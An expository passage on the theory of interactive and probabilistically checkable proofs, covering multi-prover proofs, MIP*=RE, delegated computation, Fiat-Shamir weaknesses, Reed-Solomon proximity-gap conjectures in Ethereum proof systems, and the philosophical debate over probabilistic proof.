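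*MIP* = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the advantage with a test of whether a network can be split into two parts with most of its links running between them. The same test can check a wedding seating plan. Suppose three guests are all enemies of one another, and the host claims she can seat them at two tables without putting enemies together. A single oracle asked where two of the guests sit can always name two different tables. With two oracles, the checker picks a random pair of guests and tosses a coin separately for each oracle to decide which of the pair to ask it about. The checker accepts if the oracles name the same table for the same guest, or different tables for different guests.

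Half the time both oracles hear the same name, so it pays them to answer from one seating plan. But any plan puts at least one of the three pairs at the same table, and they fail when asked about that pair. Trying every combination of answers confirms that no other strategy does better. They pass with probability at most

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6,

and a hundred rounds reduce this to about 1 in 80 million.

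The checker receives only two short answers per round, however many guests there are, so it could even ask about a wedding with exponentially many guests if a short program specified which guests were enemies. This suggests that two oracles might prove claims in NEXP, whose certificates are too long for the checker to read. But a plan for such a wedding might have only one conflict, which the checker would almost never find by asking random questions.

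Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991), overcome it with polynomials. They start from an observation by Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser that two oracles can replace one whose answers are fixed in advance. The checker puts all its questions to the first oracle, then picks one at random and puts it to the second. The second oracle's answer cannot depend on the other questions, because it has not heard them, and the first has to match that answer without knowing which question will be repeated. If there are 100 questions, a first oracle that departs from the second's fixed answers has at least a 1 in 100 chance of being caught in each run. Its chance of escaping through 10,000 runs is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The oracles may confer between runs, but not during one.

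The checker can therefore treat the certificate as a fixed table and look up any entry. It requires the table to list the values of a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the certificate when every variable is 0 or 1. Two different low-degree polynomials differ on most inputs, so changing one entry in the certificate changes most of the table. Random lookups test whether the table is close to such a polynomial. The sum-check protocol then shows that the conflicts across the whole certificate add up to zero, with each term squared so that negative values cannot cancel positive ones. In the last step, the checker looks up the values it needs in the table.

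Two oracles can go no further than this, and adding more doesn't help. A complete list of each oracle's answers to every possible question is a certificate of exponential length, which a machine with exponential time can test against every sequence of coin tosses. The calculation that placed a single oracle within PSPACE fails here because it picks the best reply separately on each branch of the tree. An oracle in its own room has to give the same reply on every branch where it has been asked the same questions, and a machine with polynomial memory cannot keep track of all those replies.

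MIP, the class of claims that two or more isolated oracles can prove, therefore equals NEXP. The result surprised other researchers, because Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had found a black box relative to which several oracles could not prove some coNP claims.

With this theorem, the benefit of tolerating error no longer rests on a conjecture. If the checker must never accept a false claim, adding oracles does not take it beyond NP. The record of a successful conversation, coin tosses included, is still a certificate, because if the claim were false, lying oracles could each memorise their own part of the record and sometimes get the claim accepted. Joel Seiferas, Michael Fischer and Albert Meyer proved in the 1970s that NEXP is larger than NP. So some claims that no efficient checker could verify with certainty, however many oracles it questioned, can be checked with a negligible chance of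 error.

Babai and colleagues note that nobody has proved that a checker with coins needs the oracles, because polynomial-time programs with coin tosses might be able to decide every NEXP claim by themselves. Hardly anyone believes they can, and even if they could, the gap between certainty and high confidence would remain.

### An oracle whose answers cannot change

An oracle in conversation can adapt its lies to earlier questions, but a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input cannot. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan used this property in the late 1980s to define *program checking*, which tests whether a program meant to compute some function gives the right output on a particular input. The checker may run the program on other inputs too. It should accept if the program is correct on every input, and almost certainly reject if the output in question is wrong.

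Suppose a program is meant to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic. If it answers "yes", the checker can run it again to build a renumbering point by point, then test that renumbering, so it never accepts a false "yes". If the program answers "no", the checker runs the hidden-coin test for non-isomorphic graphs with the program in the oracle's place, asking each time whether the renumbered graph is isomorphic to the first. As with the program for permanents, rejection shows only that the program has a fault somewhere.

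A written proof is also a fixed set of answers, and Babai and colleagues describe their fixed oracle as a very long proof that a checker can test quickly. Other theorists then asked how little of an ordinary proof a checker needs to read. By 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy had proved the *PCP theorem*, named after "probabilistically checkable proofs". Proofs of NP claims can be written in a form, polynomial in length, that a checker can test by tossing about log n coins and reading a constant number of bits. A correct proof always passes, and any supposed proof of a false claim fails at least half the time.

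To see how a few bits can be enough, take the solution x true, y false, z true, written 101. Instead of these three bits, the oracle writes down for each of the eight subsets of the variables whether the number of true variables in it is odd (1) or even (0):

| Solution | none | x | y | z | x, y | x, z | y, z | x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
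| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two solutions differ in one bit, but their tables differ in four of their eight entries. At any length, two different solutions give tables that differ in exactly half their entries.

The checker can test whether a long table has this form by reading three bits at a time. It picks two subsets at random, adds their entries (counting 1 + 1 as 0), and compares the result with the entry for the variables that belong to exactly one of the two. A table that usually passes agrees with a genuine one almost everywhere. If each condition fixes whether some sum of variables is odd or even, the checker can then test many conditions at once by adding up a random selection of them and looking up the total in the table. If any condition fails, the combined condition fails half the time. Conditions of this kind are easy to solve without an oracle, so for general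 NP claims the oracle also supplies a table for products of pairs of variables, and the checker tests that the two tables match.

With n variables, the first table alone has 2ⁿ entries, far too many for a proof of polynomial length. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes the encoding that solves this problem. The encoding first represents the solution as the values of a polynomial, as in the two-oracle proof, and then adds a table of odd and even sums for each value. Each table stays small because each value is only a few bits long.

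A hundred repetitions reduce the soundness error to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the number of bits the checker reads still does not depend on the length of the proof. The checker can also reach certainty by trying every possible sequence of coin tosses, since it tosses only about log n coins and there are only polynomially many sequences. If more than half of them lead to acceptance, the claim is certainly true. But the checker then has to read much more of the proof, possibly all of it, and gains nothing over an ordinary certificate.

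Suppose instead that the checker must be certain and can read only a constant number of bits. It then doesn't need the oracle. For each sequence of coin tosses, it can try every possible value of the bits it would have read, and under perfect soundness a combination leads to acceptance only if the claim is true. This takes polynomial time, so the checker can verify only claims in P. If it tolerates some error, it can verify claims in NP while still reading only a few bits. With unlimited reading, it could verify those same claims with certainty.

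Debates can be sampled in the same way. Condon and colleagues imagine a busy voter who hears only a few random sound bites from two candidates. They prove that if the candidates use a suitable format, a judge who reads a constant number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the claims in PSPACE, with a small chance of error on one side only. They also describe a judge for the same claims who never names the wrong winner but sometimes says it cannot tell.

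The judge can do without the coins by reading slightly more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that reading about log n bits is enough for any problem that a debate can decide. This works because Alice can write out every step of the judge's final calculation, and Bob can point to one step that is wrong. The judge then reads only Bob's pointer, which takes about log n bits in a transcript of polynomial length, and the few bits involved in that step.

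### Oracles that share entanglement

Two people in separate rooms who cannot exchange messages can still each hold one of a pair of *entangled* particles. Quantum theory predicts that the results of measuring these particles match more closely than any plan agreed in advance would allow, though neither person can use them to send a signal. Experiments have confirmed this prediction many times.

Entanglement helps the liars at the small wedding. Each oracle measures its particle along one of three directions, 120 degrees apart, depending on which guest the checker names. With a suitably prepared pair, they always name the same table for the same guest, and they name different tables for different guests three times in four. They therefore pass with probability

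1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8,

which is more than the 5/6 that a plan allows. A checker that relied on the old bound would underestimate its risk of error.

Honest oracles can use entanglement too, so for years it was unclear whether entanglement made the checker stronger or weaker. Tsuyoshi Ito and Thomas Vidick showed in 2012 that entangled oracles can still prove every NEXP claim. In 2019 Anand Natarajan and John Wright extended this to claims with certificates of doubly exponential length. Yuen's *A visit from Alice and Bob* gives the example of a travelling salesman whose map has so many cities that the checker cannot store even the number of cities. A short program outputs an exponentially long program, which describes the map.

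In January 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Henry Yuen announced that there is no such limit. They prove that two classes of claims, MIP* and RE, are equal. MIP* is the class of claims that entangled oracles can prove to a polynomial-time checker that needs no quantum equipment. RE is the class of claims that a computer can confirm by running for as long as it takes. The standard example is the claim that a given program eventually halts. If it does, running it will show this, but no computable function of the program's length bounds how long this takes.

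"MIP* = RE" (2020) shows how to turn any program M into a game in which the checker sends one question to each oracle and receives one answer from each. If M halts, the oracles have a strategy that always wins. If M runs forever, they win with probability at most 1/2, however much entanglement they share. Repeating the game with fresh questions makes the chance of error negligible. The checker's work depends on M's length, not on its running time.

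The main tool is *compression*. It replaces a game that takes the checker about 2ⁿ steps with one that takes a number of steps polynomial in n, while keeping a sure win a sure win and a chance of at most 1/2 at most 1/2. This requires three changes to the original game:

1. The questions are too long to send, so the checker makes the oracles produce them by measuring their own entangled particles. Short test questions confirm that they measure correctly. By the uncertainty principle, one kind of measurement destroys the information that another would have given, which stops each oracle from learning the other's question.
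2. The answers are too long to read, so the oracles encode them as a probabilistically checkable proof, and the checker reads a few places in it.
3. These steps weaken the guarantee against liars, so the checker plays many copies of the game in parallel to bring their chance of winning back down to 1/2.

Each game is then defined using a later one. In game n, the checker runs M for n steps and accepts if M halts. If M does not halt in that time, the checker plays the compressed version of game 2ⁿ. This definition is valid by a standard theorem about programs that use their own descriptions.

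The sequence starts at game 1 and runs through games 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 to game 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, whose number has almost 20,000 digits. If M halts within that many steps, the oracles can win the last of these games with certainty, and by compression they can also win game 1 with certainty. If M never halts, the sequence has no end. By compression, winning each game with probability above 1/2 requires at least as much entanglement as winning the next one, and the minimum amount required grows without limit along the sequence. No finite amount is enough, so lying oracles win game 1 at most half the time.

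The oracles can prove in this way that a program halts, but not that it runs forever. A polynomial-time checker can still verify with certainty only the claims in NP.

The theorem also settled two questions outside computer science, both in the negative, as Vidick describes in *MIP*=RE*. Boris Tsirelson had asked whether two mathematical descriptions of entanglement predict the same correlations, and Alain Connes had asked in 1976 whether matrices of finite size can approximate certain infinite systems of operators.

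The full proof runs to more than 200 pages. In a revision of October 2026, Ji and colleagues thank the reviewers of the *Annals of Mathematics* for their corrections and report that they used large language models to help formalise the main statement in Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. The formal proof differs slightly from the written one, for instance by using a more general theorem about parallel repetition that OpenAI had already formalised. *MIPco = coRE* (Lin, 2025) gives a shorter argument for the theorem, which still uses compression but does not need to track how much entanglement the oracles require.

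Lin also shows that what entangled oracles can prove depends on how their entanglement is described. The original theorem gives each oracle its own physical system. A more general description lets both act on one shared system, provided that the order of their measurements makes no difference. Under that description, oracles can prove exactly the claims that a computer could refute if they were false, such as the claim that a program *never* halts. Ji and colleagues also construct a game that lying oracles with separate systems win at most half the time, but that lying oracles with a shared system can always win. A checker therefore needs to know which description fits its entangled oracles, as well as that they cannot communicate.

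An experiment could in principle look for the difference. Gao, Yu and Zhi (2026), in *An Explicit Counterexample to Tsirelson's Problem via a Linear System Game*, fully specify a game with 1,417,152 equations in 1,889,684 variables and verify in Lean that it separates the two descriptions. The checker asks one oracle for the values of the three variables in an equation and the other for the value of one of those variables. Only oracles of the second kind can win every time. But even two oracles with no entanglement can lose as rarely as once in 4,251,456 rounds.

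## Cheaper checks and the assumptions behind them, 1992 to 2026

Even an honest oracle in the sum-check protocol has to do far more work on a large formula than any real machine could. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) designed proofs that an ordinary computer can give. They replaced Merlin with a "muggle", the Harry Potter novels' word for a person without magic.

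Their claims concern computations that finish in polynomial time, so the checker could settle them by running the computation itself and asks for a proof only to save time. One of their examples is a project in which volunteers' home computers search radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A malicious volunteer could falsely report that a recording contains no such signs. The platform behind the project suggested giving each task to several volunteers, which helps only if most of them answer correctly.

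### Checking a computation layer by layer

Goldwasser and colleagues treat a computation as a circuit of simple gates. The gates form layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. Let n be the length of the input, S the number of gates and d the number of layers, which is the circuit's *depth*. Their protocol takes

- the honest oracle a time polynomial in S;
- the checker a time of (n + d) times a power of log S;
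- a conversation whose length is d times a power of log S.

An honest oracle always convinces the checker, and a lying one does so with probability at most 1/2 per run, however much computing power it has. Repeating the check makes that chance negligible.

The saving is large when the circuit is shallow. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion gates by the standard method but only 11 layers, one that multiplies entries and ten that add up the products in pairs. The checker's running time depends mainly on the number of inputs, which here is two million. Reading the whole circuit would take too long, so the theorem requires a circuit regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate. The circuit must also specify the whole computation, which excludes computations that consult a person's judgment along the way.

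For example, a small circuit might have inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5 and two gates that compute 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. Working modulo 101 again, the checker turns the outputs into the polynomial 6 + 14X, which equals 6 at X = 0 and 20 at X = 1. It picks a random X, say 5, and gets 76. An oracle that claimed outputs of 6 and 21 would have to justify a value of 81 instead.

In terms of the inputs, the correct value is

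(1 − 5) × (2 × 3) + 5 × (4 × 5) = 76.

This is a sum, so the sum-check protocol applies. The inputs are represented by the polynomial W(X, Y) = 2 + 2X + Y, which gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 at the four combinations of zeros and ones. Sum-check reduces the claim about 76 to claims about two values of W, and one more random choice merges those into a claim about a single value, such as W(3, 10) = 18. The checker knows the inputs, so it can confirm this itself. In a deeper circuit, it would not know the values in the next layer down and would have to repeat the procedure layer by layer until it reached the inputs, so the work grows with the depth.

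If each step of a computation depends on the previous one, the circuit can be nearly as deep as the computation is long, and the checker saves little. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2018) describes a 2016 protocol by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum that covers many such cases. It works for any polynomial-time computation whose memory s is below √n, and the checker runs in time roughly n + s² × n^δ, where δ can be any fixed number above zero.

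Goldreich also shows that the gap between certificates and interrogation reappears among these easier claims. If the claim is that some five people in a network of a thousand all know one another, their names are a very short certificate. Checking directly that no such group exists would require looking at about 8 trillion groups, and there is no obvious certificate that a checker could test in little more time than it takes to read the network. An interactive proof lets the checker test the claim that quickly. In each round, the checker reduces a claim about the number of groups of one size to a claim about the number of groups one person smaller, in a related network.

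### False proofs that nobody can find

As Goldreich explains, a check that takes this little computation and holds against every liar can cover only claims that a computer can decide in polynomial time with memory not much larger than the input. This is because a program with that much memory could work through every possible conversation between the checker and the oracle. For other computations, the checker has to settle for a weaker guarantee.

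In 1992, Joe Kilian found a way to check an oracle's answer with less work. He started from the PCP theorem, which shows that an oracle can write a long proof that a checker tests by reading a few random places. The proof is too long to send, but if the oracle keeps it and answers questions about it, a lying oracle can make up each answer after hearing the question. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, notes that such a liar could succeed every time.

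Kilian's oracle therefore commits to the proof first, using a *hash function*, which scrambles data of any length into a short string, such as one of 256 bits. The oracle hashes each piece of the proof, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string is left, which is the root of the *hash tree*. It sends the root to the checker, who then chooses which places to read. For each place, the oracle reveals the piece and the neighbouring hash at every level. The checker uses these to recompute the path to the root. In a proof with a billion pieces, the path has 30 levels, so the extra hashes for each place take up 960 bytes.

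To change a piece after sending the root, the oracle would need a *collision*, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because each step up the tree turns 512 bits into 256, so on average 2²⁵⁶ inputs share each output. Finding one by trial takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Cryptographers assume that no method is much faster for a good hash function, but nobody has proved this.

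Researchers call this kind of guarantee *computational soundness*, and they call proofs that have only this guarantee "arguments". In Micali's definition, a false claim has either no proof or only proofs that are "practically impossible to find". An oracle with unlimited computing power could find any that exist.

In return, Micali's checker can check a computation of 2ⁿ steps in time polynomial in n, because its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. A single oracle could then prove who wins any position in n by n chess without a move limit, which it probably could not do if the proof had to be sound even against liars with unlimited computing power. Micali's result requires a hash that behaves like a random function and is long enough to resist a liar who can do as much work as the honest oracle, which must still carry out all 2ⁿ steps.

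Goldreich gives a reason why nobody has established computational soundness without assumptions. An oracle with polynomial memory can lie as successfully as one with unlimited power. If small circuits could solve every PSPACE problem, an oracle with modest computing power could lie just as successfully, so limiting its power would give the checker no extra protection. A proof that a protocol stops computationally limited liars but not unlimited ones would therefore also prove that some PSPACE problems have no small circuits, which is still an open question.

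### Replacing the coins with a hash

Kilian's checker still has to toss coins while the oracle waits. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had proposed replacing the coin tosses with a hash of the conversation so far. This suits protocols with public coins, because anyone can recompute the hash. The oracle can work out every question itself and send the whole conversation as one message, which anyone can check at any time. Micali used this method to turn Kilian's protocol into a short written proof.

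The checker no longer uses randomness, so a message supporting a false claim either always passes or always fails. If the protocol covers claims outside NP, some false claims must have messages that pass, and the checker's only protection is that those messages are hard to find.

A lying oracle can also search for favourable numbers in private. In the earlier example, an oracle that claimed four solutions for "x₁ or x₂" had at most a 2 per cent chance of success in a live interrogation. With a hash in place of the coins, it can prepare a hundred false first messages, hash each one, and send one only if it gives a favourable number. If the hash behaves randomly, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does. An oracle that also varies the second message is practically certain to succeed within about 10,000 attempts.

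Repeating a protocol may not help when a hash replaces the verifier's live challenges. If the protocol has error 1/2, a liar survives 100 successive live runs with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With a hash, the liar may be able to vary its message in the first run until the hash gives a favourable result, keep that message, and do the same for each later run. At about two attempts per run, it would need only about 200 attempts in total. Designers therefore require *state-restoration soundness*, which limits a liar's chances even when it can go back and try again.

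They express the result in *bits of security*, where b bits means that cheating takes about 2ᵇ attempts. An error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ in a live check, about one in a trillion, would satisfy almost anyone, but a computer that makes a billion attempts a second can make 2⁴⁰ attempts in 18 minutes. A million such computers would take 38 years to make 2⁸⁰ attempts and 40 million years to make 2¹⁰⁰. The usual target is 128 bits.

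| Guarantee | Example | Can a false claim pass? | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete certainty | Pratt's certificate for a prime | No | the proof that the test is correct |
| High confidence | sum-check with live coin tosses | With at most a stated probability, whatever the oracle does | fair coins that the oracle cannot foresee |
| Computational soundness | a hash-tree proof in a single message | Yes, if the liar does enough work or finds a shortcut | limits on the liar's computing power and assumptions about the hash |

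### A failure for every hash function

The case for Fiat and Shamir's method rests on a 1996 proof by David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern. They treated the hash as a black box that returns a fresh random value for each new input, an assumption known as the "random oracle model". A real hash function is a short, public program. From the early 2000s, theorists deliberately designed protocols that are secure with the black box but insecure with every real hash function. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), many programmers assumed that no protocol in use had this weakness.

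Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, studied a standard protocol that combines the layer-by-layer method of Goldwasser and colleagues with a commitment to a secret input. When the verifier sends random coins during the exchange, the protocol is sound as long as the commitment holds. The one-message protocol replaces those coins with the output of a hash function. They proved that for every choice of hash function, a version of this one-message protocol accepts a false claim. They also showed how to rewrite almost any program so that it computes the same results but allows a false proof about its output. A user who knows only what a program computes therefore cannot tell whether a proof about it is reliable.

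The protocol is vulnerable because it handles general-purpose programs, including ones that compute the hash function. This does not contradict the 1996 proof, because no short program can compute a truly random function. The layer-by-layer protocol is unaffected when the checker flips its coins during the exchange.

Khovratovich and colleagues alerted Polyhedra, a company whose Expander system uses this kind of proof, and it quickly issued a patch. A month later, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another defence. Both the patch and this defence keep the program under test too simple to compute the hash. Khovratovich and colleagues know of no attack on a protocol with such restrictions, but they cannot say whether it is secure. For some kinds of computation, theorists have proved Fiat and Shamir's method sound under more standard assumptions, without the black box, but it is unclear whether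 those versions can be practical.

Experts disagreed about how dangerous the attack was. Justin Thaler told Quanta Magazine that he worried more about programming errors in the near term, since users were unlikely to choose the programs that the attack needs. Such errors have already led to real attacks, for instance when programmers left the claim itself out of the hash. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* called the result exciting in theory but expected no practical break from it. Ran Canetti thought an attacker might slip a malicious version into complex code unnoticed, and Yogev believed that someone could use the attack to steal money. Thaler's argument depends on who picks the program, so it is weakest for systems that accept programs from strangers.

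*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the finding to systems that automatically convert a program into a set of equations and then prove a claim about the equations. The affected systems include variants of Spartan and Aurora, two well-known proof systems. Fenzi proposes computing the first hash from the equations instead of the program, and proves that this makes the converted system as sound as the underlying protocol for equations.

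### Conjectures about nearly correct tables

A different kind of assumption failed in late 2025. Many deployed systems use a hash tree to commit to a table that should list the values of a low-degree polynomial. The checker reads random entries to test whether the table is close to a correct one. The correct tables form a *Reed–Solomon code*, whose *rate* ρ is the number of coefficients in the polynomial divided by the number of entries in the table.

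If a table differs from every suitable polynomial in a share δ of its entries, a single lookup misses the problem with probability about 1 − δ. Existing proofs justify this analysis for δ up to 1 − √ρ, the *Johnson bound*. Designers conjectured that the analysis holds almost up to 1 − ρ, the code's *capacity*. With ρ = 1/2, each lookup misses with probability about 0.71 at the Johnson bound and 0.5 near capacity. Reducing the error to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes 256 lookups under the proven analysis and about 128 under the conjectured one. Relying on the conjecture halves the number of entries the oracle has to open and shortens its proof.

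The analysis is harder when the checker saves work by combining several tables with random weights and testing only the result, much as sum-check merges two doubtful claims. This is safe if bad tables rarely produce a good mixture. A *proximity gap* means either all the mixtures are close to low-degree polynomials or almost none are. A stronger property, *mutual correlated agreement*, limits how often a random mixture matches a polynomial in many places where the original tables do not.

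The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, offered a Proximity Prize for settling these conjectures. Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement* lists several papers that appeared within days, including one by Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen. The forum post *When Lists Go Super Saiyan* credits them with the first result against the belief that the codes behave well all the way to capacity. Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (2025) then disproved three conjectures behind the security of deployed systems, including those about correlated and mutual correlated agreement up to capacity. It proposed weaker versions that stop slightly below capacity.

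Fenzi and Sanso (2025), in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, turned the problem into an attack whose success depends on how many polynomials lie close to the same table. For codes built from a small field, they found this number large enough to weaken systems with settings used in practice. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, gave a simple counterexample for another common family of codes. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *List-Decoding Counterexamples Yield Lower Bounds on Mutual Correlated Agreement Error*, linked the two problems by showing how tables with many nearby polynomials also produce bad mixtures.

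These results do not show that everything beyond the Johnson bound is unsafe. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves that a related family of codes has a proximity gap up to capacity. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the remaining questions.

### From conjectured bits to proven ones

Ethereum's developers plan to have one computer execute a block of transactions and prove the result, so that the others need only check the proof. Anyone who could forge a proof could create money that the system's rules don't allow. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the time to produce a proof had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and the cost had fallen by a factor of 45.

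In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) had asked for 128 bits of security, with 100 acceptable in the first months. After the conjectures were disproved, Kadianakis warned that a system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80. That would cut the time needed by the million computers above from 40 million years to 38 years. The Foundation therefore decided to count only provable bits and set limits on proof size, since higher security usually makes proofs longer. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, moved the last deadline from the end of December to the start of December.

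| Deadline in 2026 | Provable security | Largest final proof | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| end of February | no minimum | no limit | add the system to soundcalc, a shared tool for estimating security |
| end of May | 100 bits | 600 KiB | describe how the system combines its proofs |
| early December | 128 bits | 300 KiB | give a written argument that the whole system is sound |

The written argument matters because a system can combine sound components in an unsound way. Sun (2026), in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension*, announced provable 100-bit security for a service run by the company Axiom. The figure is Axiom's own. "Provable" means that the estimate no longer uses the disproved or open conjectures about codes. The estimate still treats the hash as a random function, and Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this assumption can fail.

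Another way to recover the lost bits is to prove more about the codes. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced a public contest in August 2026 to raise the proven security of one fixed problem about Reed–Solomon codes towards 128 bits. SNARKs are short, one-message proofs like those Ethereum uses. Contestants use AI agents to look for better bounds, and Lean checks every proof before the score changes, so nobody has to trust the agents.

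## Whether a negligible chance of error is as good as certainty, 1976 to 2026

Engineers who build proof systems treat a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of error as if it were zero, but mathematicians generally do not. Since the late 1970s they have had fast random tests for prime numbers, with a chance of error they can make as small as they like, yet they do not count passing such a test as a proof. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether mathematicians have a good reason for this. The arguments also matter to anyone who has asked an oracle random questions and must decide how far to trust its answers.

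### A test that is certain in one direction

In 1976 Gary Miller described a quick calculation that can show that an odd number n is composite, using a smaller number b. The calculation halves n − 1 repeatedly until the result, d, is odd, then finds the remainders that b^d, b^(2d), b^(4d) and so on, up to b^(n−1), leave on division by n. Each remainder is the square of the one before, modulo n. If n is prime, the last remainder is 1, and only 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave 1, so the remainders must either all be 1 or include n − 1. If neither is true, b is a *witness*, and n is certainly composite.

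If 91 were prime, dividing b⁴⁵ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1 or 90 for every b from 1 to 90, where the exponent 45 is half of 90. But 2⁴⁵ leaves 57, so 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13). Testing 10 does not show this, because 10⁴⁵ leaves 90. Of the numbers from 1 to 90, 72 are witnesses, meaning that testing them shows 91 is composite, and the other 18 are not.

Miller had to assume an unproved extension of the Riemann hypothesis to show that a short list of values of b was enough. Michael Rabin avoided the assumption by choosing b at random. In 1980 he proved that at least three quarters of the numbers below any odd composite n are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes the test for k random choices of b with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a trillion for twenty choices. A prime always passes. Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen had published a similar test, with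 a different kind of witness, in 1977.

The verdict "composite" is thus certain, while "prime" is only overwhelmingly likely. In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena announced a polynomial-time test that is never wrong in either direction. Software still uses random tests to find the large primes that encryption needs, because they are much faster. The philosophical question remains, since many other claims that a checker can test at random have no known polynomial-time test that is never wrong.

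### Fallis's challenge

The philosopher Don Fallis defended Rabin's test in his dissertation, *A Defense of a Probabilistic Method of Establishing Mathematical Truths* (1995), and in papers from 1997 onwards. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), he examines the goals that might lead mathematicians to reject such evidence and finds none that explains the rejection well.

Real proofs do not always provide certainty. The proof classifying the finite simple groups, a family of algebraic structures, takes up about 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers and books, and no one person has been able to follow all of it. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, grants that it almost certainly contains some invalid steps, which experts have good reason to think they can repair. Rabin's test meets any standard of reliability loose enough to include this proof, since fifteen random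 choices bring its chance of error below one in a billion.

Fallis adds that a random test can be more reliable than a proof. Trial division, which divides n by every number up to its square root, can prove that n is prime, but for a 20-digit number this can take ten billion divisions. Twenty rounds of Rabin's test take about two thousand multiplications, so there are far fewer chances for an error. However, a single error in trial division hides a composite number only if it affects one of the few exact divisions, so the difference in reliability is smaller than these counts suggest. Persistent faults are more dangerous, because if a digit of n changes in the computer's memory early in the run, every later division tests the wrong number. A longer run leaves more time for such a fault to occur.

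A defender of proof can reply that a correct proof guarantees its conclusion, whereas Rabin's test can go wrong even if nobody makes a mistake. Fallis accepts the difference but asks what mathematicians gain from it in practice, since they cannot always tell which proofs are correct. Two groups of topologists once claimed to have proved contradictory results, and mathematicians who carefully checked both proofs found no mistake in either. Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years. Someone who doubts the outcome of Rabin's test can try more numbers. Mathematicians also do not insist that a proof explain why its conclusion is true; they accept trial division, for example, which explains very little.

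Fallis's example from 1997 is the claim that no route through a network of one-way streets visits every junction exactly once. This is a "no" claim of the kind for which nobody knows certificates that work in every case. As Easwaran describes the method, a mathematician represents each street by a piece of DNA that can link up only with the pieces for the junctions at its two ends. She mixes many copies in a test tube, then keeps only the strands of the right length that include every junction. Any strand that remains represents a route. If none remains, there is almost certainly no route, because if there were one, a strand for it would very probably have formed, given enough copies.

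Some mathematicians, including Doron Zeilberger and Gregory Chaitin, want the profession to accept random evidence because some truths have no proof short enough for anyone to produce. David Harel, whom Fallis quotes, thought answers that are very likely correct were good enough for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but not for mathematics. On a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics in 1998, Neil Tennant called inductive evidence epistemically inferior to proof. Fallis (1998) replied in *More on probabilistic proof* that this was not settled. In *Consensus vs Indubitability*, he added that a lack of exciting results provable only by random methods would not show that those methods are worse.

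### What a reader can check alone

Easwaran answers that Fallis considered what a proof does for a single mathematician and overlooked what it does for a community. He calls a proof *transferable* if an expert who considers its steps becomes convinced by them alone, without trusting the author. He took the word from Rabin, who had suggested at a meeting in 2005 that random proofs are "non-transferable".

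The number 91 is composite, but 18 of the numbers that could be used to test it are not witnesses to this. An author who knew them could pick six, such as 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22, and report that 91 had passed a primality test with six randomly chosen numbers. A reader who repeated the calculations would find them all correct. A composite number passes such a test at most once in 4,096 times, but only if the choices are random. The reader has to trust the author that they were, and no step of an ordinary proof requires trust of this kind.

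Authors could agree to take their test numbers from a fixed source, such as the digits of π. Easwaran points out that a dishonest author could then choose n to suit those numbers. If an argument needs only some prime from a large set, the author can search the set for a composite number that passes. Authors could instead take the test numbers from a hash of n, much as Fiat and Shamir hashed an oracle's messages. With 64 test numbers, a dishonest author would then expect to try at least 4⁶⁴, or 2¹²⁸, composite numbers before one passed. But the reader must assume that the hash behaves like a random function, and that assumption can fail.

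Easwaran claims only that transferability describes which proofs mathematicians accept, and leaves open whether they should use that standard. Experimental scientists do without it, as Fallis had already pointed out in *more on probabilistic proofs* (1998). Randy Pollack had remarked that the record of a run of Rabin's test does not show that anyone used a random source. Fallis replied that a published experiment does not rule out that the scientist invented the data, yet scientists still reach agreement. The blog post *Deductive proofs* (2012) connects transferability with a view of deductive proof as having a "built-in opponent", and an oracle that may lie is an actual opponent for its checker.

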